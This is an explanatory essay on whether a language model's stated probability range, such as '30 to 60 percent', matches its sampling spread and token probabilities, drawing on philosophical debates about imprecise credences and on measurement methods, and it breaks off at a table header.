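# Comparing language models' stated probability ranges with sampling spread and token probabilities

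## What a model's probability range can be compared with

People now ask language models, which are programs that continue text, for forecasts, such as whether a bill will pass or a drug trial will succeed. A model may answer with a bare "yes", a word such as "unlikely", a percentage, or a range such as "30 to 60 percent". A percentage gives one degree of confidence, and a range appears to add how firm that confidence is. Firmness can also show in how much the percentage changes when the same question is repeated or reworded. Another place it can show is in the probabilities the model computes for each piece of text it might write next, which outsiders can sometimes read.

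Comparing a model's stated range with its sampling spread and token probabilities bears on an old dispute in the philosophy of probability about whether an opinion always has one exact strength. A model that writes "30 to 60 percent" might have no exact probability for the event, or it might have one and report it loosely. It might also have no real opinion and simply write what forecasters tend to write.

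### How a model comes to write a percentage

A model reads and writes tokens: chunks of text that can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This is the next-token distribution. The software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next place. A whole answer therefore has a probability as well, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write as a product:

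$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $n$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it.

Sampling is the picking of the token. The software can take the most probable token every time, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature governs how random the draw is. With $s(w)$ for the score of token $w$, the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule for temperature $T$ as

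$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

At a temperature of $T = 1$, the software samples each token from the model's unmodified distribution. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the more likely tokens, and a higher one shifts it toward the less likely ones. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing model outputs, treats that setting as deterministic.

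Token probabilities can also show how likely a model is to state each percentage. *ConfTuner* (2025), a paper on training models to state their confidence, takes the scores for the tokens 0 to 100 at the point where a number must follow "Probability:" and converts them into probabilities, ignoring all other tokens. The result, called the number-token distribution, gives a probability for each number. Some models write two-digit numbers one digit at a time. For those, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) calculates the probability of 23 by multiplying the probability of "2" by the probability of "3" after "2". It counts "2" as the number two only if the answer ends there, because the probability of "2" as a first digit also includes numbers such as 20. The study had access only to the five most probable tokens at each position, and it excluded cases where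 the valid answers among them had a total probability below 0.90. A model that spreads its probability over many numbers is the most likely to fail that check, so the widest distributions are also the hardest to measure with such limited access.

Models leave most of the percentage scale unused. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer test questions and give their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78 and 92 percent of its reports. On an unusual scale from 0 to 73, between 71 and 83 percent of reports were still multiples of five. Even with random sampling at temperature 1, 88 percent of GPT-5.2's reports on the usual scale were multiples of five. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people round too, and that their numbers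 can look more precise than they are. Dai and Wang studied confidence in answers to many questions rather than repeated forecasts of one event, but their result is still a reason to distrust a small spread. If ten runs all return 40, the model may have a settled estimate, or its estimates may vary between 38 and 42 and be rounded to 40.

### One forecast, four observations

Suppose a storm has closed a harbor, and on 1 February someone asks a model whether the harbor will reopen by 1 March. This example and all its figures are invented.

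| What the person asks for | What comes back |
|---|---|
| A lower and an upper probability | "30 to 60 percent" |
| One percentage, ten times, each time in a new conversation | 40 five times, 45 three times, 35 and 50 once each (average 42) |
| One percentage, in two other wordings, ten times each | Averages of 38 and 55 |
| "Yes" or "No", with the probability of each token | 0.7 on "Yes" |

A stated range such as "30 to 60 percent" is text that the model generated once. Its numbers are sampled like any other tokens, so a second request might produce "35 to 55 percent". The range also depends on how the request is worded. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, ask for the smallest probability the model considers "plausible" and the largest it considers "defensible". A request for a rough range could well produce a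 different answer.

Some ranges in the literature look like ranges a model stated, but people set their bounds. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases with bounds already attached, such as "Likely" for 0.6 to 0.7, so the model picks the phrase and the researchers set the width. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had human readers put bounds on hedged answers. The readers' bounds for English averaged 0.39 and 0.61. A word without bounds can also be converted back into a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) has a model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, the word into a number, and measures how much the number changes.

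The ten percentages for the harbor show the run-to-run spread. Each comes from a new conversation because a model with its earlier "40" in context may repeat it. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) treats such fresh calls as independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the harbor model writes its number straight away, the ten estimates are ten draws from its number-token distribution, say 0.5 on "40", 0.3 on "45" and 0.1 each on "35" and "50". At temperature 0.5, the probability of drawing "40" rises to 0.69 and that of "45" falls to 0.25. At temperature 0, every run returns "40", so the spread disappears even though the model is unchanged. If the model reasons in writing first, each run reaches the number through a different text, so the runs can disagree even when the final number-token distribution in each run is very narrow.

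When a model repeats a real forecast, the results can be close together. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that roughly 96 percent of the variance was between responses rather than between repeats. But that share depends on how much the responses differ from one another. If they differ a lot, the share stays high even when repeated forecasts for the same response vary considerably.

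The averages of 42, 38 and 55 show the paraphrase spread. Averaging over runs removes much of the random variation and leaves the effect of the wording. A paraphrase can reword the event ("Will ships be able to dock again by 1 March?") or only the request, as when *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) swaps "probability" for "confidence", and a scale from 0 to 1 for percentages. It is unclear how much rewording matters for forecasts. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests models on forecasting questions, the stated probabilities stayed similar across several prompts, and the models' average squared error changed by less than about 0.01. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, is more cautious about the probabilities of phrases, which can shift between two prompts that carry the same information. Consistent answers under one wording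 are therefore only weak evidence of stability.

The 0.7 on "Yes" is an answer-token probability, a single number with no spread. At temperature 1, about seven replies in ten would be "Yes". This probability need not equal the model's estimate for the event. A person who thinks rain is 60 percent likely, and who has to answer yes or no, may say yes every time. So 0.7 can lie above the stated range without contradiction, though it is odd for a model to answer mostly "Yes" about an event that it rates at 42 percent. Dixon treats the number a model prints and the probability of a phrase as separate measurements and does not assume that they agree. When token probabilities are unavailable, repeated sampling can be used instead. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* includes a method that asks for a yes or no ten times and takes the share of yeses, which gives a result in steps of 0.1. The token probability also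 varies a little from call to call. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier measurements that found this variation largest near the middle of the scale and smallest near 0 and 1.

Most research on confidence in 2026 uses token probabilities, stated percentages and agreement among sampled answers for another purpose, to judge whether a model's answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add behavior such as hedging and refusing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the methods by the computation and access they need; a stated confidence needs only the model's text, while measuring agreement among samples multiplies the number of calls. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among samples and probes of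 the model's internal activity in 30 experimental settings, and concluded that they do not behave like measurements of the same quantity. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models and found that, on multiple-choice questions, token probabilities tracked accuracy best and stated percentages worst. The ranking is fragile, since *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better signal can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. These rankings mostly concern one number per answer, so they do not establish whether the width of a range is meaningful.

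### An opinion with no exact value

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence, and on the standard view a rational agent's credence is one exact number. The usual objection is that for many events the evidence looks too thin to fix such a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with a forecast about global temperature in 2080. If 0.75 seems the right credence in a rise of more than four degrees, it is hard to say why 0.75001 would be wrong.

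The alternative is to represent the opinion by a set of probability functions, called a credal set, which the encyclopedia compares to a committee. Each member has exact probabilities, no member's vote counts more than another's, and the committee as a whole holds the opinion. If the members' probabilities that the harbor will reopen run from 0.3 to 0.6, they all agree that reopening is more likely than rolling a six with a fair die, but they disagree about whether it is more likely than heads on a fair coin.

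A precise mixture also contains many probabilities, but it puts a weight on each. With equal weights on 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.45. For a single event, that average is exactly the agent's credence, and the spread reflects uncertainty about something that affects the event, such as how fast the repair crews work. If a ticket pays one dollar when the harbor reopens, an agent with this mixture who cares only about average winnings should buy it at any price under 45 cents and sell it at any price above that. The committee members all favor buying under 30 cents and selling above 60, but they disagree at prices in between.

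A range such as "30 to 60 percent" can describe an opinion that has an exact value or one that has none. A person can hold an opinion with no exact value without being confused about what they think. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that a person may decline to give a number because "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary". Yang and colleagues draw a related contrast for models. A model may give two answers the same point estimate because it judges them equally likely or because it knows too little to compare them, and Yang and colleagues use wide ranges to mark that ignorance. A mixture with widely scattered weights could mark it too, so a range's width alone doesn't show whether the opinion behind it has an exact value.

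### Ranges for probabilities and intervals for quantities

A model's range of "30 to 60 percent" for the probability that the harbor reopens can't be checked against the outcome in the way an interval for a quantity can. Asked how many ships used the harbor last year, the same model may answer "between 900 and 1,400". The true count lies either inside or outside that interval, so someone who asks for a hundred such intervals at 90 percent confidence can check whether about ninety contain the true value. The reopening is scored as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Neither number lies between 0.3 and 0.6, so no single outcome can show that the range was right.

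An interval for a quantity is also compatible with exact probabilities. A single precise distribution over ship counts yields a 90 percent interval, with 5 percent of the probability below it and 5 percent above. So a model's answer of "900 to 1,400" is not evidence that its credences lack exact values. Experiments on such intervals can still be informative about ranges for probabilities, but only with an argument that the results apply to them.

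### Do the spreads match, and what would it show?

For the harbor, the stated range is 30 points wide, while the ten runs span 15 points and the averages for the three wordings span 17. Whether that counts as a mismatch depends on the measure of width and partly on the number of runs, since adding runs can only widen their span or leave it unchanged.

Even if the ten runs had covered exactly 30 to 60, the match would not by itself show that the model's stated range describes the sampling spread, because someone could produce the match by raising the temperature and remove it by lowering the temperature to zero. The runs also come with frequencies, five 40s to one 50, which look more like the weights of a mixture than like a committee without weighted votes. But they are frequencies of the numbers the model writes. Treating them as weights on probabilities of the harbor reopening would require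 further argument, as would treating the smallest and largest numbers as the limits of a credal set.

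## Credal sets, precise mixtures and other meanings of a range

A range of "30 to 60 percent" can represent either a credal set or a precise mixture, but by definition only the mixture gives the event an exact probability.

### Definitions

A probability function gives each event a number from 0 to 1. It gives 1 to whatever is certain, and when two events exclude each other, it gives "one or the other" the sum of their numbers. If such a function gives 0.4 to the harbor's reopening, it gives 0.6 to its staying closed. A credal set $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of these functions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the lower and upper probability of an event $A$ as

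$$\underline{P}(A) = \inf\{p(A) : p \in \mathcal{P}\}, \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \sup\{p(A) : p \in \mathcal{P}\}$$

Here inf and sup are the tightest lower and upper limits on the values. When the set includes its own edges, they are simply the smallest and largest values. The members that give reopening its lowest probability give staying closed its highest, so the limits obey the rule

$$\overline{P}(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A)$$

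A range of 0.3 to 0.6 for reopening therefore implies a range of 0.4 to 0.7 for staying closed. If a model wrote "30 to 60 percent" for reopening and "50 to 60 percent" for staying closed, those numbers could not all be lower and upper probabilities from one credal set.

Mathematicians often also require a credal set to be closed and convex, as *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (Škulj, 2022) does. A closed set includes its edges, and a convex set includes every weighted average of any two functions in it. A set of just two probability functions, one giving an event a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.6, would have to be expanded to include all their weighted averages. This would leave the lower and upper probabilities unchanged, so a stated range cannot show whether the values in between belong to the opinion.

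Ranges for separate events also lose information. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and so can the probability of drawing yellow. The two probabilities add up to exactly 2/3 in every member of the credal set, but this can't be inferred from the two ranges alone. A model that stated exact lower and upper probabilities for black and yellow would therefore describe its credal set only partially.

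If a precise mixture puts weight $w(\theta)$ on each possible probability $\theta$, and the weights total one, the agent's credence is the average $\int \theta\, w(\theta)\, d\theta$. Suppose the weight is the same everywhere between 0.30 and 0.60 and zero elsewhere. Then the credence that the harbor will reopen is

$$P(A) = \int_{0.30}^{0.60} \theta \cdot \frac{1}{0.30}\, d\theta = \frac{0.60^2 - 0.30^2}{2 \times 0.30} = 0.45$$

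The credal set that contains every value from 0.30 to 0.60 has no weights on those values, so it has no average. Using the midpoint as an average adds a rule that is not part of the opinion.

The two ends of a range don't determine a mixture either. If the weight rises steadily from zero at 0.30 to a peak at 0.60, the average is 0.50, whereas even weight gives 0.45. So a reader who knows that a model's "30 to 60 percent" stands for a precise mixture still doesn't know the model's credence.

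### Why outcomes cannot reveal a mixture's width

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) explains why scoring forecasts against outcomes cannot identify the right width for a mixture when each event happens or fails to happen only once. The paper's Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model that takes another model's point estimate and returns a distribution over the event's probability. It builds this distribution from Beta distributions, which are curves on the scale from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A Beta distribution's mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and for a given mean it gets narrower as the parameters grow.

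Compare Beta(3, 2) with Beta(30, 20). Both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are 0.20 and about 0.07. To find the probability that either one gives to the event, average over every possible value of $p$:

$$P(y=1) = \int_0^1 p \cdot \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\, dp = \frac{B(\alpha+1,\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total weight one. Both curves give the event a probability of 0.6, which is 3/5 for the wide curve and 30/50 for the narrow one. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Both curves score $\ln 0.6$ (about −0.51) if the event happens and $\ln 0.4$ (about −0.92) if it doesn't, so their expected scores are equal whatever the true probability is. For the same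 reason, the flat mixture from 0.30 to 0.60 gets the same score as a bare "45 percent".

Scoring the possible values one at a time doesn't help, because a forecaster then does best with a width of zero, however uncertain they are. The average squared error of values drawn from a mixture equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance, so for a given mean, a wider spread increases the error.

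More questions don't help either, as Dai and colleagues confirmed in a simulation. They generated 30,000 questions of three kinds, with probabilities drawn from Beta(50, 10), Beta(5, 5) or Beta(10, 50), and gave each question a single outcome. Then they trained a small neural network to recover the distributions from the outcomes alone. It got the means roughly right (0.78, 0.43 and 0.14, against true values of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17) but the widths badly wrong. For the first kind of question, the network returned Beta(1.4, 0.4), which has a standard deviation of about 0.25, five times the true one. When the researchers added simulated human forecasts, consisting of 1,000 draws from the true distribution, the network returned Beta(44.8, 9.1), close to the true Beta(50, 10).

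Dai and colleagues remark that infinitely many samples would, in theory, identify the parameters. But by their formula, the probability of an outcome with its own draw of $p$ depends only on the mean, so even a million such outcomes would not reveal the distribution's width. Several outcomes that share a single draw of $p$ would reveal it, because the probability that two such events both happen is the average of $p^2$, which is 0.40 for Beta(3, 2) and about 0.365 for Beta(30, 20). Repeated tosses of one bent coin share a draw in this way, but the harbor's reopening by 1 March can happen at most once, so it provides no repeated outcomes.

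### Three other meanings of a range

Someone who writes "30 to 60 percent" may mean something other than a credal set or a mixture over the event's probability. The table lists five meanings, each with something the writer might add if asked to clarify.

| Meaning | What the speaker might add |
|---|---|
| Credal set | "No single number in there is my credence." |
| Precise mixture | "It depends on how fast the crews work. Averaging over that, I'd say 45." |
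| Forecast of one's own later estimate | "I'd say 45 now, but an afternoon's reading could move me to 30 or to 60." |
| Report of disagreement | "The shipping analysts I've read are spread over that range." |
| Rounded or conventional hedge | "About 45, but I don't want to sound too exact." |

A forecast of one's own later estimate is compatible with an exact credence now, and nearly requires one. An agent who follows the rules of probability and expects only to learn more must already have a credence equal to the average of the credences it expects to reach. The arithmetic is the same as for a precise mixture, but the weights are on the agent's own future opinions. The width of the range therefore depends on how much thinking or reading the speaker has in mind. More thought won't change a credence of 0.5 about a coin known to be fair. Anyone watching the harbor, however, will have a credence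 near 0 or 1 by the evening of 1 March. A range of this kind is incomplete until the speaker says how much further inquiry it covers. It is then an interval for a quantity, and one can check it by letting the speaker think for longer and looking at the new estimate.

Dai and colleagues derive the widths of their ranges from disagreement among informed people. For questions on Metaculus, a site where users submit probabilities, they train the calibrator to match the histogram of users' forecasts. For Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, they use a histogram of the market price over time. They treat both as noisy samples from a true distribution over the event's probability. This is a strong assumption, although the resulting widths do help to predict forecasting errors. Two analysts who give 30 and 60 percent may each be quite sure of their figure. A hundred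 forecasters who have all read the same report may agree closely even if it contains little evidence. A market price that climbs steadily from 30 to 60 percent as good news arrives will produce a wide histogram even if the traders agreed every day.

A person who reports disagreement can also have a credence outside the reported range, for example if they think all the analysts are too hopeful. A language model's range might likewise report disagreement, since its training text contains many people's forecasts. The model could reproduce the spread of published opinion about harbors without having a credence about this particular harbor.

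Rounding and convention are harder to detect, because they affect single percentages as well as ranges. Dai and Wang found that most of the confidence figures models write are multiples of five, as are "30" and "60". In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2022), the economists Pamela Giustinelli, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari asked older Americans for the percent chance that they would develop dementia, then asked whether the answer was exact or approximate and what number or range they had in mind. Nearly half of the respondents had imprecise probabilities, and almost a third of those with precise ones had rounded them. So a single "50 percent" can stand for a range. Researchers could easily ask a model the same follow-up question, but the reply would be more generated text, and the model might accept whichever explanation the question offers.

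### The case for credal sets

Most philosophers who defend credal sets claim that thin evidence rationally permits, or even requires, an opinion with no exact value. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, separates this from the descriptive claim that human minds are too coarse for a credence of 0.8 to differ from one of 0.8000000000000001. The distinction matters for language models because a model might have an imprecise opinion where an ideal reasoner would have an exact one, or the other way round. The philosophical arguments can't settle which kind of opinion a particular model has, but they clarify what having each kind would involve.

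Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complains that people confuse two uses of a set of probability functions. In the first, the agent has a single exact credence, and the set lists the candidates that nobody has yet ruled out. Levi calls this the "black box" reading, in which the box contains one function that observers, perhaps including the agent, can't see clearly. In the second, the box contains several functions that Levi calls permissible, meaning that the agent may use any of them to evaluate a choice.

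If a researcher sends the harbor question to a model ten times and reports "somewhere between 35 and 50", the range describes only the spread of the model's answers, unless there is some further reason to think that the model's opinion itself contains several probability functions.

Levi uses the urn to show that the two readings permit different choices. The argument comes from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg posed about these four bets, each of which pays $100 or nothing:

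| Bet | Pays if the ball is |
|---|---|
| I | Red |
| II | Black |
| III | Red or yellow |
| IV | Black or yellow |

A person offered I or II may well choose I, because the proportion of red balls is known. The same person may choose IV over III in a separate decision, because 60 balls are certainly black or yellow. No exact probabilities make both choices strictly better than the alternatives, because I is better than II only if red is more probable than black, while IV is better than III only if black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, which requires black to be more probable than red.

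Levi's credal set for the urn contains every probability function that assigns 1/3 to red and divides the other 2/3 between black and yellow. An option is "E-admissible", in Levi's term, if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one member of the set. Bet I qualifies because some members assign black less than 1/3, and bet II qualifies because others assign it more. III and IV both qualify for the same reason. When expected payoffs leave a choice open, the agent may use a second test, such as picking the option whose lowest expected payoff across the members is highest, and that test selects I and IV. A person with one hidden exact credence, however, should use the same best estimate in both decisions, so if they pick I they should also pick III.

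The statistician Peter Walley defended credal sets by arguing, in a 1991 book that Elga quotes, that when there is little evidence about a claim, beliefs about it "should be indeterminate". He also connected such beliefs to a gap between buying and selling prices, like the committee's gap for the harbor ticket. Carr points out that such a gap is evidence of an imprecise credence only if agents with exact credences always maximize expected payoff. Someone with an exact credence who dislikes trading with strangers will show a gap too.

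Walley also distinguished between incomplete and exhaustive interpretations of any stated range. On the incomplete interpretation, a range can be wide partly because the agent's opinion has not been fully elicited, and more questions might narrow it. On the exhaustive interpretation, the opinion itself accounts for all the width. Walley mostly used the incomplete interpretation, and conceded that the exhaustive one requires judgments as fine as exact credences do.

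The philosopher James Joyce gives the fullest argument from sparse evidence for credal sets. Joyce wrote in 2005 that the right response to ambiguous or incomplete evidence is "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". His 2010 example, which Carr discusses, is a coin from a factory that can make coins of any bias. Someone with no idea of this coin's bias might give equal weight to every bias from 0 to 1. This produces a credence of 0.5 in heads, but it also makes every number of heads in a hundred tosses, from 0 to 100, equally probable. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. So this person should prefer betting $100 on fewer than 17 heads to betting it on rolling a one. Joyce doubts that anyone with so little information about the coin is entitled to such a specific preference, and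 proposes a credal set that includes every bias the evidence leaves open.

Joyce's argument counts against a flat mixture as much as against a single probability of 0.5, because the weights have exact consequences even when they are spread widely.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, admits that credal sets look attractive. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, and it seems foolish to have an exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste. Lack of evidence alone doesn't explain this, because most people know almost nothing about whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even, yet 50 percent is clearly about right. No number is obviously right for the next object from the bag. Elga nevertheless concludes that a perfectly rational agent always has exact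 credences, because there is no good account of how an agent with a range should act.

The argument uses two bets on a proposition $H$, for example that it will rain tomorrow:

| | $H$ is true | $H$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Gain $5 | Gain $5 |

The agent cares only about money, knows in advance that bet B will follow bet A, and keeps the same opinion about $H$ throughout. Refusing both bets would be a mistake, because accepting both guarantees a $5 gain. An agent with an exact credence never refuses both. Bet A is favorable whenever the credence is below 0.6 and bet B whenever it is above 0.4, so at least one of them is always favorable.

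If the agent's range is instead 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of bet A, $15 - 25p$ dollars, runs from a gain of $12.50 at the bottom of the range to a loss of $5 at the top. Bet B runs from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Each bet has a positive expected value under some probabilities in the credal set and a negative one under others. A natural rule lets the agent accept or refuse either bet in this case, but it also lets the agent refuse both and pass up a guaranteed gain. With the harbor's narrower range, from 0.3 to 0.6, bet A breaks even at the top and has a positive expected value everywhere else. Cutting the prize from $15 to $12 makes bet A's expected value negative near the top, and the two bets together still guarantee $2.

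Elga considers ways a defender of ranges might forbid the double refusal. One is to have the agent bet according to the midpoint of its range. If the range is 0.1 to 0.8, the agent should pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if $H$ is true. But if evidence about a bag of odd objects can't justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly $45.

Alternatively, refusing bet A could narrow the agent's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, which would make bet B attractive, but the agent would then become more confident of rain just because it declined a bet. A third proposal is that the agent should plan to accept B when it refuses A, and a fourth is that a sequence of choices can be irrational even when each choice in it is fine. Elga answers both with the example of Sally, an agent who cares only about money. When Sally considers bet B, her possible gains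 and losses are the same whether or not she has turned down bet A. Elga argues that rationality can't require different things of her in two situations that are alike in every way she cares about.

A defender of credal sets is most likely to resist this last step. Levi had already accepted that an agent may follow different permissible functions in different decisions. Levi's rule does exclude refusing both bets if the agent faces a single choice among all four combinations, because accepting both then has a higher expected value than refusing both under every function in the set. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent who decides on one bet at a time must also justify the whole series of choices. Elga finds it obvious that a rational agent wouldn't refuse both bets and says that there is no further argument for this.

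In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that his argument fails against one well-known rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value, across the members of the set, is highest. Suppose an agent follows this rule and can predict its own later choices. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B, since B on its own could have a negative expected value, and it will end with nothing. If it accepts A, it will then accept B to guarantee the $5. Foreseeing this, it accepts A. However, the same rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid learning something relevant. The errata also strengthen one of the original objections with Sarah Moss's finding that betting by midpoints can produce a pattern of bets that no agent with exact credences would make.

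Other philosophers have looked for better rules. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* defends credal sets against Elga, partly by arguing that exact credences represent suspended judgment poorly. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers a rule that gives the right answer about the two bets, then constructs a more elaborate series of bets that defenders of credal sets find harder to handle. The two-bet argument as Elga first gave it therefore doesn't refute credal sets, but it does show that they cause problems in decisions made one after another. A model that refused both bets wouldn't necessarily have a credal set, since it might simply have failed to notice that the bets add up to a sure gain.

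### Carr's alternative

Carr argues that the complaint about arbitrary exactness also applies to credal sets. If the evidence about the bag can't favor a credence of 0.44 over 0.45, it can't favor a range of 0.2 to 0.8 over a range of 0.2 to 0.80001 either. If a defender of sets responds by allowing both ranges, a defender of exact credences can just as well allow several exact credences. If the defender of sets instead requires the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chance is unknown, nearly all uncertain opinions become equally uninformative, because people hardly ever know objective chances.

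Carr thinks the best answer is that ranges have blurred edges. Values near the middle fit the evidence better than values further out, and a weight on each value can record how well it fits. But a rational agent already has opinions about how well various credences fit the evidence, and those opinions are themselves credences. If the weights are those credences, the credal set becomes a precise mixture.

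From this, Carr argues that if some evidence really is imprecise, it calls for uncertainty about which credence is rational, and the agent can still have an exact credence. Someone might be 45 percent confident that the harbor will reopen and also think that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence could be anywhere between 30 and 60 percent confident. Carr would answer Joyce's coin example similarly. A person can have a credence of 17/101 in fewer than 17 heads while doubting that the evidence justifies precisely that number. The number describes the person's state of mind and doesn't imply a claim to special knowledge of the coin.

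An exact credence can also reflect ignorance in how it changes with new evidence. Suppose two people are both 50 percent confident that a coin will land heads, one because she is certain the coin is fair and the other because he gives equal weight to every possible bias. After three heads in a row, the first is still at 50 percent, while the second has moved to 80 percent. Carr concludes that the difference between knowing a lot and knowing little can show up in the rest of a person's opinions, even if the credence itself is precise.

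Defenders of credal sets often reply that when the evidence doesn't support any exact number, having an exact credence goes beyond the evidence. Carr argues that even if it is indeterminate which exact credence is rational, it doesn't follow that an inexact credence is rational. Suppose you promise to pay someone £100 if they wear neon yellow trousers, and the trousers turn out to be a borderline yellow. It may be indeterminate whether you owe the money, but it doesn't follow that you should pay in some indeterminate way.

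Carr does not claim to have refuted credal sets, and allows that weights on a blurred range may be a different mental state from credences about rationality. The weights are also exact numbers, so one can ask what evidence supports a weight of 0.2 over 0.20001. Carr answers that an agent can be uncertain about the weights as well. This is consistent, but the exactness Joyce objects to then reappears at every level.

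Carr's most cautious suggestion is that an agent betting on the harbor should act on its credence in reopening and set aside its doubts about whether that credence is rational. An agent at 45 percent with many doubts would then bet just like an agent at 45 percent with none. The agent's credence also doesn't have to be the average of the values it thinks might be rational. Some philosophers defend a principle that would require this, but Carr's view doesn't depend on it. Without that principle, a model whose state fitted Carr's description could, without contradicting itself, write "35 percent" as its point estimate and "30 to 60 percent" as its range, even if it put most of its weight near the top of the range.

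## How to measure the spreads on one scale

A stated range has two ends, repeated answers form a list, and a number-token distribution attaches a weight to each number. A researcher can compare them by expressing each as a standard deviation in percentage points, which measures how far values typically lie from their average. For $n$ estimates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$, it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

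and its square is the variance. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes up for the fact that a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true one. The ten harbor estimates (40 five times, 45 three times, 35 and 50 once each) have a standard deviation of 4.2 points.

A stated range has a standard deviation only under an assumption about how the values are distributed. If every value from 30 to 60 is equally likely, the standard deviation is $30/\sqrt{12}$, or 8.7 points. If the range marks the middle 90 percent of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, it is 9.1, and if the range extends one standard deviation on each side of the average, it is 15. A credal set puts no weights on its members, so the 8.7 is only a way to compare its width with other spreads and is not part of the opinion.

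### Repeated runs

To measure run-to-run spread, a researcher sends the same prompt many times, each in a new conversation, with the same model version, settings and number format. Small lapses in these controls can look like changes in the estimate. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models how likely cancer trials were to be completed and required a final line with only the number. In an earlier round, less strict parsing software had misread some replies that began with a trial code. Google also began serving a newer Gemini model under the same name between the two rounds.

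The gap between the lowest and highest estimate is the most obvious thing to compare with a stated range, but it depends on the number of runs. If estimates are uniform between a lower end $L$ and an upper end $U$, the expected gap is

$$E[\max - \min] = \frac{n-1}{n+1}\,(U-L)$$

| Runs | Expected gap, uniform on 30 to 60 | Expected gap, normal with the same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | 20 points |
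| 10 | 25 | 27 |
| 20 | 27 | 32 |
| 100 | 29 | 43 |

So even if a stated range of 30 to 60 matched the model's estimates perfectly, five runs would span only 20 points on average, and more than 25 only about one time in five. If the estimates are uniform, multiplying the observed gap between the highest and lowest by $(n+1)/(n-1)$ corrects for this, which turns the harbor's 15 points into 18. The correction is wrong for a normal distribution, because the gap keeps growing with more runs. The standard deviation doesn't keep growing this way, but it is imprecise in small samples. With roughly normal estimates, its typical error is about a third of its value for five runs and a sixth for twenty.

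Several studies report run-to-run spreads for probabilities. Fezzi repeated 150 forecasts six times with each model. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran GPT-5.4, inside a system that builds forecasts from separate pieces of evidence, on 50 events from the prediction market Polymarket. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) made each forecast twice with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, taking the median of five samples each time. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compared two answers to the same prompt from models running on local computers. The last two studies give the average difference between two answers, which is about 1.13 standard deviations for normally distributed estimates. The table converts each spread to a standard deviation, and then to the width of a uniform range with the same standard deviation.

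| Source | Reported spread | Standard deviation | Equivalent range width |
|---|---|---|---|
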